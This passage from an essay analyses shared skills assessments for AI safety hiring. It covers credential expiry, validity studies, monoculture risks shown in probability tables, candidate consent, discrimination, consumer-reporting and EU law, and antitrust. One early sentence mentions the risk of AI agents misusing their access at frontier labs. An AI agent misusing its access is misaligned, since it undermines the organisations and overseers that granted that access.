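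An assessor could follow OffSec and put an expiry date on results for the more changeable skills. A year might be reasonable for a supervised practical test. A result valid for a year would still help someone applying to five employers in one season, but it would lack the main attraction of the CFA charter, which people can use throughout their careers.

Computer security is the most common skill in the labs' postings on the 80,000 Hours board, and it may not need a new assessor because OSCP and other credentials already exist. A lab could start giving them some weight in a first screen now. They would cover only part of the job, since protecting a frontier model also means guarding against staff who might steal it and AI agents that might misuse their access.

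### Evidence that arrives in time

Published validity studies have had little influence on whether employers accept a credential. Employers adopted the CFA charter, the actuarial exams and OSCP without much public evidence that they were valid, and the best study of the USMLE came decades after its introduction. AI safety employers behave similarly when they trust references from people they know. An assessor might therefore win their trust before proving that its test works, especially if respected researchers designed the test.

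But managers had other reasons to trust the older credentials. They could watch many colleagues with the same qualification over many years, and they could see that the exam covered knowledge people used at work. A new AI safety test would have no long record, and after a few model releases employers could not be very sure it still measured the right skill. So they would need a validity study more, yet be less likely to get one while the test was current.

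Suppose an assessor tests candidates in January 2027. They start work that summer, their supervisors rate them a year later, and the results appear at the end of 2028. If AI models keep improving at the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of task they can complete will have doubled six or seven times by then. The study would show whether the 2027 test had worked for people hired in 2027, but it would be much weaker evidence about a rewritten test for candidates who work with far more capable models.

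Assessors can shorten the delay by giving new tasks to researchers whose ability employers already know and checking whether the best ones score highest, as Anthropic seems to have done informally with its own team. They could also keep some tasks unchanged between versions, so that evidence about the old version remains relevant to the new one. Both methods could reveal a useless test within weeks, though assessors would still need to track how people perform in their jobs.

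Laws and orders don't guarantee such evidence either. The AI Talent Act, a bill introduced in Congress in December 2025, would help federal agencies share technical tests and lists of candidates for AI jobs. According to congress.wiki's summary, the bill wouldn't require anyone to validate material on the shared platform before agencies use it.

### Penalties for misconduct

The older professions can punish people who cheat or behave badly. A state board can take away a doctor's licence to practise. Professional bodies can expel actuaries and withdraw a CFA charter. OffSec can cancel a credential and ban a cheat from future exams. These penalties also make the credential more informative, because holders have something to lose after passing.

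The size of the penalty depends on how much people need the credential. Losing a medical licence ends a doctor's career, but losing a voluntary AI safety score would matter little in the early years because the candidate could apply for jobs without it. People might hear quickly about serious misconduct in such a small field, but informal reputation is unreliable and can be unfair to someone who never hears the accusation. An assessor could mark a result as withdrawn on its lookup page after a hearing and an appeal, but this would protect only the employers that checked the page and took the withdrawal seriously.

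## Costs and legal limits of one shared assessment

If many employers relied on one assessment, a good candidate it misjudged would lose their chance with every one of those employers. Employers told Abraham Rowe that they feared repeating a single assessor's mistakes, but candidates have more to lose. Candidates also have legal rights, and in late 2026 several of the American rules that support them are changing or before the courts.

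### One mistake at five employers

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30% of good candidates and wrongly pass 10% of weak ones. The table shows what happens to someone who applies to all five.

| Outcome | Five independent screens | One shared screen |
|---|---|---|
| A good candidate fails everywhere | 0.24% | 30% |
| A weak candidate passes at least once | 41% | 10% |

Good candidates average 1.5 wrong rejections from five employers, whether the employers screen independently or share one assessment. With independent screens, almost every good candidate still passes at least one, and a person needs only one job. A shared screen gives 70% of good candidates a chance at all five employers and the other 30% a chance at none. However, it does protect employers from weak candidates who apply widely until one employer passes them by mistake.

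Real employers fall between the two columns. They read the same CVs and phone some of the same referees, so their mistakes overlap. Some good candidates are also harder to recognise than others. If half of the good candidates face a 10% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half, perhaps career changers, face 50%, the average is still 30%. But even without a shared test, about 1.6% would be rejected by all five employers, more than six times as many as in the table. Employers that share a test can also weigh the results differently and add their own stages, so their decisions would rarely be identical.

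### How a more accurate test can lead to worse hires

A shared test could make hiring worse overall even if it makes fewer mistakes than the tests it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

Suppose two employers each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whoever hires them. The employers pick in random order. Each has its own test, which ranks the candidates correctly 70% of the time and otherwise puts the best one last. A shared test makes that mistake 10% of the time.

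| Tests used | Chance that both employers miss the best candidate | Total value of the two hires |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer's own | 9% | 14.1 |
| Shared test for both | 10% | 14.0 |
| Shared test for one, own test for the other | 3% | 14.7 |

When the shared test is wrong, both employers miss the best candidate. With separate tests, the second employer usually corrects the first one's mistake, so together they hire slightly better people. Yet neither employer would give up the shared test while the other kept it, because the expected quality of its own hire would fall from 7.0 to 6.85.

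The loss here is under 1%. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, though they also construct extreme cases where the hires' total value is negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that it is not a grave risk there. Employers can reduce the loss by using the results strategically, according to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). For example, a small safety organisation that knows every lab has the same list might approach strong candidates slightly lower on it.

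These results are a reason to keep some independent testing, but not to reject a shared first screen. An employer that can consider 100 people instead of 20 probably gains more than it would lose in these models.

### Measurements of repeated rejection

The largest study of real applicants, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The employers used pymetrics, a company that screened people with online games meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone the model did not recommend.

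Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the decisions had been independent, with the overall rejection rate of about 42%, roughly 3% would have got no recommendation, though people who apply for four jobs may choose more selective ones. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. These shares were this high partly because applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a bad session counted against them for most of a year.

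Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as chance would predict, which suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess at pymetrics. But the fictitious CVs were deliberately similar in quality, which weakens the comparison because the companies had little reason to agree about which ones to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so even a perfect test would reject the same weak applicants repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, so their study can't show how many of these rejections were mistakes.

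An earlier study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023), supports this caution. It found that different AI models tended to fail on the same cases in every dataset examined. A statistical model in which some cases are harder than others fitted these results better than one that treated all cases alike.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures the problem by dividing the observed rate of failing everywhere by the rate that independent decisions would produce. In the five-employer example, this ratio is about 6 when career changers are harder to recognise and about 123 when the employers share one screen. An assessor could publish the same ratio for its own candidates.

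Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them, because the models weighted the same games differently. But applicants would need to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In AI safety, separate scores would keep some of this variety because labs could weight them differently, but a single pass mark would remove it.

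### People whom personal networks miss

Hiring through personal networks already works somewhat like a single shared assessment. Many AI safety employers trust references from the same small group of researchers, so a candidate unknown to that group can be rejected by all of those employers for the same reason. A shared test would at least let that candidate show what they can do.

There is some evidence that tests find such people. Anthropic found strong new graduates through its take-home test, and the Johannesburg certificates helped people with the worst job prospects most. At MATS, by contrast, mentors favoured applicants with a referee at a safety organisation.

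Tests can also exclude outsiders in new ways. Coaching and leaked questions favour people with money and contacts. The pymetrics models disadvantaged some racial groups even though the games contained no obvious demographic information. Nobody has directly compared tests with personal networks in AI safety, so we can't say which would exclude more good people.

An assessor could avoid much of the risk by offering an additional route to an interview. Suppose the five employers keep their independent screens but also interview anyone who passes the shared test. A good candidate would then miss out on every interview only if all six screens wrongly rejected them, which happens in about 0.07% of cases. This would help outsiders most, but employers would save little time because they would still run their own screens.

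### What candidates are willing to share

Some candidates fear that one bad result would count against them with every employer. Ávila, who wrote *On failing to get EA jobs* under that pseudonym, had 18 rejections, many of them from AI safety programmes. Ávila would let employers pass on a CV but not work test results or evaluations, so that one failure would not "cascade to every application". Ávila would also let the CV circulate for no more than a year, because skills change.

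After writing this, Ávila was rejected about nine more times and then accepted three times. One person's experience proves little, but employers who had seen the earlier results might never have looked at the later applications.

Consent and an expiry date would meet most of Ávila's requests. Retakes would also help people who had a bad day. If the errors were all due to luck, a second attempt would cut the wrongful failure rate from 30% to 9%, but it would also raise the share of weak candidates who pass from 10% to 19%. A retake would help much less if the test consistently misses someone's abilities.

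Sharing only good results changes what employers conclude about applicants who report none, so it may be less safe for candidates than it looks. Suppose 40% of applicants are good, 70% of the good applicants and 10% of the others pass the test, and only those who pass tell employers.

| Share of applicants who take the test | Chance that an applicant without a result is good |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
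| Half | 31% |
| 90% | 21% |
| All | 18% |

When few people take the test, employers can infer little from a missing result. Once nearly everyone takes it, employers will reasonably suspect that a person without a result has failed, so refusing to take part will hurt a candidate's chances. Exact scores add to the pressure through a process economists call unravelling. If only people with high scores reveal them, those just below have a reason to reveal theirs too, so that employers don't assume their scores are lower still, and so on down the scale.

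An assessor could slow this process by never revealing who has taken the test and by reporting results in broad bands. Employers could also agree to look at results only for applicants they were about to reject. The test would then give those applicants a second chance, and people without a result would be no worse off than they are now.

### American discrimination law

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an American employer can be liable for "disparate impact" if it uses a test that screens out one racial group or sex at a higher rate, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. The employer can defend itself by showing that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Evidence that a test predicts job performance therefore serves as a legal defence as well as a way to win trust, and an assessor without such evidence would leave its customers more exposed to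 liability.

The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, compares groups' pass rates. If 60% of one group pass and 45% of another, the ratio is 0.75, which is below 0.8 and may prompt an investigation if chance can't explain it. At pymetrics, 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants got a recommendation, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 in 10.6% of positions, which received 26% of Black applicants' applications. This happened even though the company had tried to remove bias from every model. An AI safety assessor should therefore check pass rates for every score and every type of job, because the overall rate can look fair even when some of these are not.

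The federal government is withdrawing from this area. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in an opinion that the reading of Title VII used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, is unconstitutional. The rules at issue include the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on selection tests. CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that under the opinion, aptitude tests would be presumed job-related, which would help an assessor.

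But the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or stop applicants from suing under federal or state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. However, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general declared in September that they would keep enforcing disparate impact law. An assessor would be unwise to rely on the federal position alone.

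New York City adds its own requirements for AI hiring tools, including a yearly independent bias audit and ten business days' notice to candidates. Mills reports that the city began issuing fines in 2026, of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

### Whether an assessor can be sued for discrimination

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether applicants can sue the company that screened them as well as the employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, after employers that used it rejected him 80 to 100 times. The law firm Proskauer explains that a federal court in California has let the case proceed on the theory that a third-party vendor may be liable under federal discrimination law.

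In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, attribute this to the allegation that Workday designs and runs its tools in California. This matters for AI safety because a new assessor might well be based in Berkeley, where MATS and Constellation both operate.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject other proposed groups that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features and decides whom to reject. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not found that Workday discriminated.

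An AI safety assessor could also say that employers make the final decisions, but that defence would be less convincing than Workday's if the assessor set one pass mark and employers rejected everyone below it.

### Whether an assessor is a consumer reporting agency

The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. If it applied to a shared assessment, employers would need to tell candidates about the report in a separate document and get their written permission. They would also have to warn candidates before rejecting them because of the report, and candidates could see and dispute it, as New England Biz Law Update (2026) sets out. A charity that ran the assessment could still be covered, because the Act includes organizations that do this work on a cooperative nonprofit basis.

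A case against Eightfold AI is testing whether the Act covers hiring scores. Two applicants sued in January 2026, alleging that Eightfold gathered data about them from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub and scored their likely success from 0 to 5 for employers. According to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*, they have to prove that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures, but not that it was biased. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The question was still open when Mills reviewed the case in October.

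A body that sets its own test is in a better legal position than Eightfold. The Act exempts information only about "transactions or experiences" between a person and whoever makes the report. According to National Law Review, this exemption could matter in the Eightfold case. An assessor that reported only how someone did on its own test might qualify. It would be much harder for a database that combined finalist places, mentors' ratings and other programmes' scores to qualify.

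Federal guidance doesn't settle whether the Act applies. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the Act covered algorithmic hiring scores, but it withdrew that guidance a year later, Built In reports. An assessor could follow the Act's rules anyway, since candidates largely want what the rules require, including being asked for permission, having access to their results and being able to dispute errors. The main burden would be warning candidates before rejecting them, because an employer with 670 applicants might have to send hundreds of warnings.

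### The EU AI Act and data protection

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. A language model that marked work tests would probably fall under these rules, but a test that only people marked would not. Suppliers must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Employers that use the system must oversee it and tell candidates about it.

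Bommasani and colleagues give the original start date for these duties, 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for recruitment systems, to December 2027 at the latest. An assessor should confirm which date applies before using AI to mark candidates in the EU.

European data protection law applies to every kind of assessment, with or without AI. An assessor must have a legal basis for holding results, use them only for purposes compatible with the one it collected them for, and delete them when it no longer needs them. Consent is a weak basis if candidates can't realistically refuse, which could happen once most applicants share their results. The rules also restrict changes of purpose like Triplebyte's plan to publish existing users' profiles by default.

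Two rulings by the EU's highest court are relevant to a shared test. In 2017 it decided that exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are a candidate's personal data, so candidates can usually ask to see the comments. This may make examiners less frank. In 2023 it ruled that a German credit-scoring company was itself making an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on its score. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects. By the same reasoning, an assessor that marks automatically could take on more legal responsibility the more employers relied on its scores. Having a person review failing results would reduce that risk and catch some mistakes.

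### Competition law

Labs compete for the same researchers, so their lawyers will ask whether sharing information about candidates restricts that competition. Charles He, who supported the common application planned in 2022, argued that it need not break antitrust law, because each organisation would still control its own hiring and pay. In his view, a violation requires harm, such as deliberately holding down salaries, and a service meant to help everyone would not cause such harm.

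This is a supporter's opinion, and good intentions are not a complete legal defence. American antitrust enforcers treat agreements to fix pay, or not to recruit each other's staff, as illegal in themselves. In 2010, Google, Apple and four other technology companies settled a Justice Department case over promises not to approach each other's employees. A 2002 lawsuit alleged that the system that matches American doctors to residencies held down their pay. Congress passed a law to protect that system in 2004, but AI safety employers have no such protection.

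An independent assessor that sends a test score to each employer separately creates much less legal risk. The risk grows if employers agree to reject everyone who fails, share planned salaries or tell each other whom they intend to hire. Organisations joining the pooled hiring round proposed in 2026 would need legal advice first, because they would promise not to recruit elsewhere.
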